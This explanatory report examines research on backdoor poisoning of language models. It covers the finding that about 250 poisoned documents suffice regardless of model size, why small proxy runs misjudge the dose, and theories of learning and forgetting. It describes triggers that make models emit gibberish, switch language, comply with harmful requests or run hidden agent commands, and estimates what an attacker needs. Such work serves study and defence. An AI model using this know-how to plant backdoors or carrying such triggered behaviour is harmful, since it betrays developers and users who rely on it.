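# Near-constant poison counts and how scaled-down proxy runs get the dose of poisoned data wrong

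## Poisoned training data and the small runs used to forecast large ones

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters part of an AI model's training data so that the finished model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that recognized computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are exposed because so much of their training text comes from the public web. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish a blog post that later ends up in a training set.

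Before paying for a large training run, developers usually train a much smaller model to predict how a dataset will affect the large one. Whether the small run can reveal poisoning depends on how much poisoned data it includes, which changes when developers shrink the dataset.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and current models have billions of them. The text comes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A document is one item in the dataset, such as a web page or a file of code. Documents differ greatly in length, so a group of documents can be a small share of the dataset's documents but a large share of its tokens.

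Models are trained on batches, which are groups of passages processed together. For each batch, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, works out which direction to move each parameter to improve the predictions, and moves them all slightly in those directions. This update is called a gradient step. The learning rate sets the size of the step, so a higher rate makes each batch change the model more. Developers usually lower the rate as a run goes on.

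Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran some of the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an openly published model family. The model's original training used 143,000 batches, each containing 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. Each gradient step therefore used about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run used about 300 billion.

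Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power. The model learns general patterns of language and a good deal of knowledge by predicting text from a huge, varied collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Attackers can target either stage. They can poison pretraining data through the public web. Souly and colleagues suggest that they might also poison fine-tuning data through the outside contractors who supply some of it, though researchers have studied that route less.

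### Backdoors, triggers and how researchers score them

A poisoned document is a training document that someone places in the data to teach the model a behavior its developer does not want. All other training documents are clean data. Many poisoning attacks try to plant a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, or a feature that is harder to spot, such as a white square in an image (NIST's glossary) or a writing style shared by one social group (Souly and colleagues).

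In one harmless example of a backdoor, the researchers trained Pythia models to switch from English to German after a certain three-word phrase. A model with this backdoor continues in English after any other English prompt, so a tester who never types the phrase has no reason to suspect anything.

The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. If a tester adds the trigger phrase to 100 English prompts and the model switches to German on 90 of them, the rate is 90%. Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed in English when the phrase was absent and when a similar phrase replaced it. Without those checks, a tester could mistake a model that switched to German at random for one with a backdoor.

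They chose German because a change of language shows up immediately and researchers can track it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals would have no effect until after fine-tuning, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

### Why bigger models get more data

A developer with a fixed computing budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that when the model doubles in size, the training data should double too. They estimated the best amount of data at about 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 20 billion for 1 billion parameters and 205 billion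 for 10 billion parameters, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter at each size.

They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computing as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. Researchers have since called a model "Chinchilla-optimal" if its training set has about 20 tokens per parameter.

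The reason the ratio stays put is visible in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs. It gives the final prediction error, or loss, of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows; A, B, p and q are constants estimated from the runs. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model means less data. The ratio D/N that minimizes the loss is then proportional to C^((p − q)/(p + q)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the fitted p and q are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes as C grows.

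The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, and it is less certain than the principle of increasing model size and training data together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites research in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. Developers also deliberately train small models on more data than the rule suggests, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run once it has users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Researchers still commonly use the rule to size experiments. In some of its runs, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) pairs models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter.

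A fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model size they pretrained from scratch. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, these documents hold 420,000 tokens. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, of which the poison makes up 0.0035%. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and the poison's share falls about 22-fold, to 0.00016%.

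An attacker who had to poison a fixed share of the training data would need more documents as the dataset grew. Souly and colleagues note that earlier pretraining experiments assumed a fixed percentage, in one case 0.1%. With documents of the same length, 0.1% means about 7,000 poisoned documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger. Scale would therefore protect the developer if the attacker needed a fixed percentage, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

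### Why developers rely on proxy runs

The full run is the large training run whose result a developer wants to forecast. A proxy run is a smaller, cheaper training run that stands in for it. The reason to use proxy runs is mostly financial. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically afford to train the largest models only once.

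A standard approximation, which Hoffmann and colleagues also use, puts the cost of a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens therefore costs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations. The 13-billion-parameter model with 260 billion tokens costs about 2.0 × 10^22. The small run is about 1/470 as expensive, so for every million dollars of computing in the large run it needs a little over $2,000. The saving is this large because it comes twice over: the small model has about 22 times fewer parameters and also trains on about 22 times fewer tokens.

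Developers use these forecasts mostly to choose training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives two typical questions: whether adding a source of text improves accuracy, and whether removing one makes the model more toxic. The people asking these questions often work separately from those who train the final model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes specialized data teams at AI companies that decide how strictly to filter out poor text, how aggressively to remove duplicates and how to balance sources. Such a team trains a small model on each candidate dataset, or a subset of it, using the same settings for each. It ranks the datasets by the models' loss and passes the best one to the team in charge of the full run.

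Small runs are also commonly used to set the proportions of a data mixture, such as how much code to include beside web pages and books. Finding good proportions by trial and error at full size is expensive, so researchers try to predict them from smaller experiments (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026). In one procedure, described in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), researchers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the proportions, and use it to pick a mixture for larger-scale training. This relies on the mixtures keeping the same ranking as the models grow. The size of the proxies depends partly on budget. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that many teams use mid-sized models with plenty of tokens, that many research institutes cannot afford this, and that very small proxies tend to be inaccurate on harder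 skills such as mathematics and code.

Small runs often rank datasets correctly, but those rankings depend on broad properties of the data. If a fifth of a dataset is computer code, about a fifth of any large random sample will be code too, so a small model trained on the sample gets the same mix as the large one. But if the dataset has only a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, the sample may contain so few of them that a small model has almost nothing to learn from.

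### Count and share in a smaller dataset

The poison count, written β, is the absolute number of poisoned documents in a training set. The poison share, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is the fraction of the whole set that is poisoned. Researchers compute the share in documents or in tokens, and the two results differ whenever poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, controls the share by tokens and adds the poison to an unchanged set of clean documents.

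The shrink factor, s, is the size of the full run's dataset divided by that of the proxy run's. For datasets of 260 billion and 12 billion tokens, s is about 21.7. A developer shrinking the dataset can treat the poison in two ways.

A proportional proxy trains on a random sample of the full dataset, so on average the poisoned share stays the same and the number of poisoned documents falls by a factor of s. A developer who doesn't know about the poison builds this kind of proxy by default. A count-preserving proxy keeps every poisoned document and shrinks only the clean data, which multiplies the poisoned share by about s. To build one, the developer must know which documents are poisoned, for example because the developer planted them as a test.

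| Run | Training tokens | Poison count (β) | Poison share, by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Proportional proxy | 12 billion | about 12 | 0.00016% |
| Count-preserving proxy | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |

Either proxy may contain the wrong dose. Under-dosing means giving the proxy run less poison than would reproduce the full run's effect, and over-dosing means giving it more. Which one occurs depends on what drives the effect. For a backdoor that depends on the count, the threshold count, T, is the smallest poison count that reliably produces the backdoor in a given setting. If T were 200 in both runs of the example, the full run would acquire the backdoor, but the proportional proxy, with about 12 poisoned documents, would show no sign of it. If the effect depended on the share instead, the proportional proxy would have the right dose and the count-preserving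 one would exaggerate the danger.

Other things change along with the dose. The proxy model usually has fewer parameters, and it takes fewer gradient steps. With batches of the size Pythia used, 12 billion tokens take about 5,700 steps and 260 billion take about 124,000. The learning rate may also differ. Hoffmann and colleagues list a peak rate of 0.0001 for Chinchilla and 0.00004 for the larger Gopher. Another difference is the number of times a model goes over the same data, and *Repetition Mismatch* attributes the failure of data-mixture experiments to scale to a mismatch in this number. A run with 1/470 of the compute cannot match the full run on all of these quantities at once, so the designer of a small run needs to know which ones must be held fixed for its result to carry over.

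## The 2025 experiments that found a near-constant poison count

### Earlier experiments fixed a percentage

The assumption that an attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024). They considered this realistic because earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their pretraining data. An attacker might therefore alter about 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone.

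The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried to teach them four behaviors. Three were backdoors: producing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over another or get a fact wrong. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, every behavior except complying with harmful requests was still measurable after fine-tuning. For the gibberish backdoor, they then reduced the poisoned share in tenfold steps to 0.0001%. The attack was clearly effective at 0.001% and above.

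These results fit a rule based on the share of poisoned tokens and a rule based on their number equally well, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.001% is always a million. The two rules differ only when the dataset grows. Using one dataset size also gave the smallest model about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, whereas developers normally train larger models on more data.

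### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grew, to tell the two rules apart. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal dataset with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, to test the effect of extra clean data at a fixed model size. The eight combinations of model and dataset, each with three poison counts, gave 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

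The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the trigger. Like the switch to German, it appears during pretraining.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ in turn, then

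perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens. The team took 300 excerpts of clean text, had each model continue them with and without the trigger appended, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

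None of the runs with 100 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised it by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across the four sizes, between about 355 and 460.

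The next table converts the counts into shares, in poison tokens per million training tokens, so 35 per million is 0.0035%.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 28 per million | 70 per million |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
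| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

No single threshold share could produce this pattern. The attack failed at 28 per million on the smallest dataset but worked at 1.6 per million, a share 17 times lower, on the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model might learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the extra clean data, but the reversal also appears within a single model size. The 600-million-parameter model did not acquire the backdoor at 28 per million, with 100 poisoned documents and half the usual data, but did at 17.5 per million, with 250 documents and double the data. Similarly, the 2-billion-parameter model did not acquire it at 8.4 per million but did at 5.3.

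Within each run, the backdoor also appeared after a roughly similar number of poisoned documents, so doubling the total made it appear earlier. The poisoned documents were spread evenly on average, so the share of training completed gives the approximate number each model had trained on. With 250 documents, perplexity began to rise about 45% of the way through training in the 2-billion-parameter model (after roughly 110 poisoned documents), at 55 to 60% in the two largest (140 to 150) and at about 75% in the smallest (190). With 500 documents, it began to rise at about 25% in all four models, or after about 125 poisoned documents.

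At a dose of 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor most slowly and most weakly. Model size therefore seems to make some difference near the threshold, but the difference disappears at 500.

The older results of Zhang and colleagues also fit this pattern. In their 100 billion tokens of training data, the lowest clearly effective share of poison was a million tokens, and the next lower share tested was 100,000. In the 2025 runs, 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) worked. The match is loose because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chat conversations and measured success after fine-tuning.

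### Switching languages partway through training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of shares of poisoned data by resuming the training of an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, along with everything needed to continue the run. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

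They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint, at 71,000 batches, and continued for 300 more batches (100 according to their methods section). They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5% across runs by changing how much poison each poisoned batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared. A Pythia batch has 1,024 passages, so 300 batches contain about 307,000. If the shares refer to passages, the doses ranged from about 300 to about 15,000 poisoned passages.

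The curves for the different shares of poisoned data largely overlapped when attack success rate was plotted against the number of poisoned passages the model had trained on so far. A run at 0.1% needs 50 times as much data as a run at 5% to reach the same count, but the backdoor was about equally strong at that count in both. The main exception was that batches with a high concentration of poison needed a higher count.

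A further test varied how much clean data came before the poison. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, or about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned passages, at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, so training on four times as much clean text first did not make the model harder to poison.

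Four such batches contain about 4,100 passages, far more than the 250 documents that were enough in the other experiment. Here the behavior was different, the learning rate was at its lowest, and all the poison arrived in four gradient steps. The threshold count therefore depends heavily on training conditions, even where the amount of clean data has little effect.

Standard tests would not have exposed this backdoor. One of the poisoned Pythia models scored within a percentage point of its clean counterpart on eight common benchmarks.

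### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, which let the team vary the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while keeping the model the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. They ran each setting five times and used a second language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an answer was a refusal.

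Again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate. Adding 100 times as much clean data hardly changed the rate, although the researchers' fitted equations include a very weak dependence on dataset size. The models still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

For every poisoned example, the team added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Poisoned examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests in the dataset, and only the amount of harmless material around them changed. The experiment shows that a large quantity of unrelated data does little to dilute the poison, but not what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

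The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, where cost limited the team to a single run for most doses.

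### Tests of count against share in 2026

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, made a similar comparison for a more complicated backdoor. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to add a hidden command of its own when the trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as learned if the attack success rate reached 90%.

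No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up almost half of the dataset, but 22 of the 48 runs with a poison share between 25 and 35% succeeded. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the poison count matters and the share does not. Their data support the claim about count better than the claim about share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with a high share mostly had a high count too, and success generally rose with the share, from none of the 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. The best evidence in the study is the failures at nearly 50% poison, which are hard to explain by share alone.

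The outcome is also uncertain near a threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, differing only in random seed, ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

A pretraining study offers indirect support for a near-constant poison count when the poisoned behavior has no trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

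They set the dose as a share, and a fixed share did not produce a fixed effect. At 0.001%, the preference moved by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. Converting the shares into token counts brings several of the results closer together:

| Model parameters | Poison share | Poison tokens | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
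| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

In the first two pairs of rows, models with similar amounts of poison moved by similar amounts, although the poisoned share of their data differed tenfold. The last pair fits this pattern less well. Model size changes along with the share in every pair, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the count. A high dose can also hide the difference between the two rules. With 0.1% poison, all five models moved by 18.6 to 20.7 points, probably because the effect had nearly reached its ceiling. A researcher who tested only that dose could have concluded that the share determines the effect.

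### What "near-constant" does and does not mean

Souly and colleagues tried only three poison counts in pretraining. The threshold count for each of their models lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and the final results don't show that it is the same for all of them. It could have been 110 for one model and 240 for another. A finer search would have taken much more computing, because one more poison count for every model and dataset would have added a third to the number of pretraining runs, and the 13-billion-parameter runs already took nearly three quarters of the computing.

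The bracket still limits how fast the threshold can grow. Suppose that T increases as a power of the number of training tokens D:

T ∝ D^a

If a is 0, the threshold is constant, and if a is 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Between the Chinchilla-optimal runs at 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, D grew about 22-fold. T was above 100 in the smaller run and no higher than 250 in the larger one, so it grew by less than a factor of 2.5, and a is below ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.3. The experiments rule out a proportional increase by a wide margin but are consistent with a slow one. They are also consistent with a decrease, which the earlier onset in the larger models might suggest. Because the models grew together with their datasets, the limit on a applies to the two changes combined.

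The gap matters when someone applies the result to the datasets developers use today. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of 1,900 tokens per parameter for LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. That comes to about 15 trillion tokens, 58 times the largest dataset in the 2025 experiments. In a dataset of that size, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one token in 36 million.

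If the threshold were 250 documents at 260 billion tokens and grew at the fastest rate the experiments allow, it would be about 840 documents at 15 trillion tokens. If it were a fixed share of the training data, it would be about 14,600. For an attacker, 840 documents would still be a small number, but the experiments don't establish either figure, because the same power law may not hold over a further 58-fold increase in tokens.

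The figure of 250 documents also applies to only one behavior, producing gibberish. This is about the easiest thing to teach a model, since any random output counts as success. Zhang and colleagues could not make their models comply with harmful requests even with 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as much as 250 documents contain. Those models had not yet learned to answer such requests coherently. Souly and colleagues taught the same behavior with far less poison by fine-tuning a model that could already hold a conversation.

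*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a more recent pretraining experiment with a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command. A dose of 250 documents gave an attack success rate of 0% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model per setting and tested it after fine-tuning, whereas the 2025 pretraining experiments tested gibberish backdoors without that stage. The result means that 250 is not a general safety limit, but it does not contradict a near-constant count, since the threshold for this behavior could be constant at a much higher number.

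Anthropic expressed a similar reservation when it announced the 2025 findings, writing that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects to applying the number to agents, because planting a simple gibberish backdoor doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. That objection is sound, but it concerns the size of the threshold, not whether the threshold grows with the dataset. Evidence on the latter is still sparse for complicated behaviors in pretraining.

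The 2025 pretraining runs also leave open whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because the poisoned documents all followed one format and had broadly similar lengths. Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into a dataset could make the page longer. The runs did not test whether one document of 420,000 tokens would work as well as 250 ordinary ones.

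### Whether attacks get easier as models grow

Souly and colleagues argue that large models are easier to poison than small ones, because a larger training dataset gives attackers more places to insert documents while the number they need stays nearly the same.

They measured only the second part of that argument. With 250 or 500 documents, the backdoor worked about as well in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the 2-billion-parameter one, so the poison itself did not become clearly more powerful with size. The claim that attacks get easier rests on how developers collect their data. Suppose an attacker has placed poisoned text on M web pages, and each page has a probability p of ending up in the training set. The expected poison count is then

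β = M × p

The attacker needs about T/p pages to reach the threshold. If a developer enlarges the dataset by keeping more of the public web, p rises and the attacker needs fewer pages. If the added text comes from licensed books or another AI model, p may not change, in which case the larger dataset doesn't help the attacker.

Graf and colleagues estimated p for text that outsiders add to web pages through comment sections. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that an open research project uses to clean its data. Multiplying these rates gives a p of about 0.13%, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. They judged that automated tools could do this, though it is still far more work than writing 250 documents. The estimate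 applies to only one set of filters.

Anthropic likewise considers access to the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. A developer who filters more strictly as the dataset grows could lower p enough to cancel the attacker's advantage. The 2025 experiments cannot show how often that happens, because the researchers put the poison directly into the training data.

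## Why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share

Adding clean text can offset the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents, but only to the extent that training on the clean text undoes what the poisoned documents taught the model.

### How a model learns a backdoor and forgets it

Before a language model trains on any poisoned documents, it assigns almost no probability to the attacker's chosen behavior after the trigger. In a poisoned document, the behavior follows the trigger, so a gradient step on a batch containing one moves the parameters slightly toward producing the behavior when the trigger is present. Each later poisoned document moves them slightly further in that direction.

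Clean documents give the model little direct evidence against a learned link between a trigger and abnormal text, because they don't contain the trigger. Only a document that showed the trigger followed by normal text would contradict the link. A false claim taught without a trigger is easier to correct, since ordinary pages on the same subject usually state the truth.

Clean documents do weaken the link indirectly, because a model uses the same parameters for many purposes. A training step that improves its predictions about cooking or tax law also disturbs other things those parameters encode.

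Researchers have measured this cycle of learning and forgetting most closely with harmless facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented people and events. In most runs, the model trained on each passage ten times, at intervals of 100 gradient steps. Each exposure quickly raised the probability the model gave to the invented fact, and the gain then faded until the next exposure. The remaining gain fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly.

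The gain per exposure was about the same whether the model had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. This agrees with the Pythia experiment, in which models with very different amounts of clean training needed about four poisoned batches to acquire the backdoor. However, the version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion.

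Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact appears in a model's answers only after the probability the model assigns to it has built up far enough. If backdoors work the same way, a model can partly learn one without showing it, which would explain how 100 poisoned documents could have no visible effect when 250 had a strong one.

Forgetting continues throughout pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tested the factual knowledge of a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. In each interval, the model learned some facts and forgot others.

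### A toy model of learning and forgetting

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not fitted to any real model, shows when the number of poisoned documents should determine the result and when their share should. Suppose that β poisoned documents are spread evenly among n clean ones, that each poisoned document adds g to the strength of the backdoor, and that each clean document removes a small fraction λ of the existing strength.

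Between one poisoned document and the next, the model trains on n/β clean documents, which multiply the strength by r = e^(−λn/β). At the end of training, the last poisoned document has faded by one factor of r, the one before it by two, and so on back to the first. The final strength S is a geometric sum:

S = g(r + r² + … + r^β) = g(1 − e^(−λn)) / (e^(λn/β) − 1)

The product λn measures how much forgetting happens over the whole run. When it is small, 1 − e^(−λn) is close to λn and e^(λn/β) − 1 is close to λn/β. Dividing one by the other leaves

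S ≈ gβ

The amount of clean data has dropped out, so the count governs.

When λn is large but the model loses little between one poisoned document and the next, the top of the fraction is close to 1 and the bottom is still close to λn/β. Then

S ≈ gβ/(λn)

Since β/n is nearly the same as the poison share, the share determines how strong the poison's effect is. Poison from early in training no longer affects the model, so the strength depends on how often poison appeared recently.

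The next table shows an example where λ is one in 100 million and a backdoor would need 100 poisoned documents if the model never forgot anything.

| Clean documents (n) | Forgetting over the run (λn) | Poisoned documents needed | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | about 100 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 105 | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 1 | 158 | 0.00016% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
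| 10 billion | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001% |

The count hardly changes across the top rows of the table, while the share falls tenfold from row to row. In the bottom rows, the share stays constant and the count rises tenfold. An experimenter who used only the smaller datasets would find a near-constant count and have no sign that this pattern ends with larger ones.

In the 2025 pretraining results, the threshold count grew by less than a factor of 2.5 between the datasets of 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. If g and λ were the same for all the models, λn in the largest run would have to be below about 2.4. That still allows substantial forgetting, since at 2.4 a poisoned document from the start of training would keep only 9% of its effect.

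In the extreme case, the model forgets nearly everything between one poisoned document and the next, so nothing accumulates and S is smaller than the effect of a single exposure, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues extrapolated a limit of this kind, the learnability threshold, from their forgetting curves. If a fact recurs at intervals longer than the threshold, the effects of seeing it never build up. They expect the threshold to differ between kinds of knowledge. For the gibberish backdoor, any such limit must be longer than a billion tokens, because the backdoor still formed when 250 documents were spread over 260 billion tokens, about a billion tokens apart. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, a gap no one has tested.

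*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share. The paper reports tests on models that learn from pairs of images and captions. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it worked in datasets of up to a million examples and weakened at two and three million. A threshold share between 0.004% and 0.0075% would explain the result with 300 as well as a fixed count would. Even 300 in 3 million is 0.01%, and every success in this comparison had a share of at least 0.0075%, while the weaker results had shares below 0.004%. The decline with 75 examples does show that more clean data can weaken a backdoor when the dose is barely large enough.

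### Theories of count and share

Three mathematical treatments reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about forgetting and about the overlap between poisoned and clean data.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves a guarantee in which only the count appears. It concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier makes the attacker's chosen mistake on all but a fraction ε of triggered inputs, provided that the number of poisoned examples is at least proportional to

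(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complicated a pattern a given type of classifier can fit. The theorem also requires a minimum number of clean examples, but adding more beyond that doesn't increase the number of poisoned examples required. The proof relies on a classifier that fits every training example, clean and poisoned, without error. Such a classifier never forgets, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the toy model. The theorem gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples rather than the minimum, and for a network with billions of parameters that number would be far higher than 250.

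*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that the share is one of the main factors that determine success. Too small a share gives poor results on triggered inputs, and too large a share harms the model on clean ones. The analysis holds the share fixed as the dataset grows, so the number of poisoned examples grows without limit and cannot be what holds the attack back. It also finds that clean data interferes less when triggered inputs are more unlike clean ones. A phrase that never occurs in ordinary text is about as unlike clean data as a trigger can be, which may be why the share has mattered so little in the language model experiments.

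Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, set out to explain the near-constant count. They solved a very small model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be, meaning how much it must change the input, when a share π of one class of the training data contains it. If the model can only weigh features it already has, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a new feature, the poison makes it build a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With such a detector, cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times.

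This may explain why dilution weakens an attack less than simpler theories predict, but it doesn't imply that the required number of poisoned documents stays constant. When the share falls 22-fold, the formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size. The calculation also describes a model trained to completion and leaves out document order and forgetting. Seddik and Seddik checked the two exponents on images with poison shares from 1% to 36%, thousands of times higher than those in pretraining.

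### What sets the rate of forgetting

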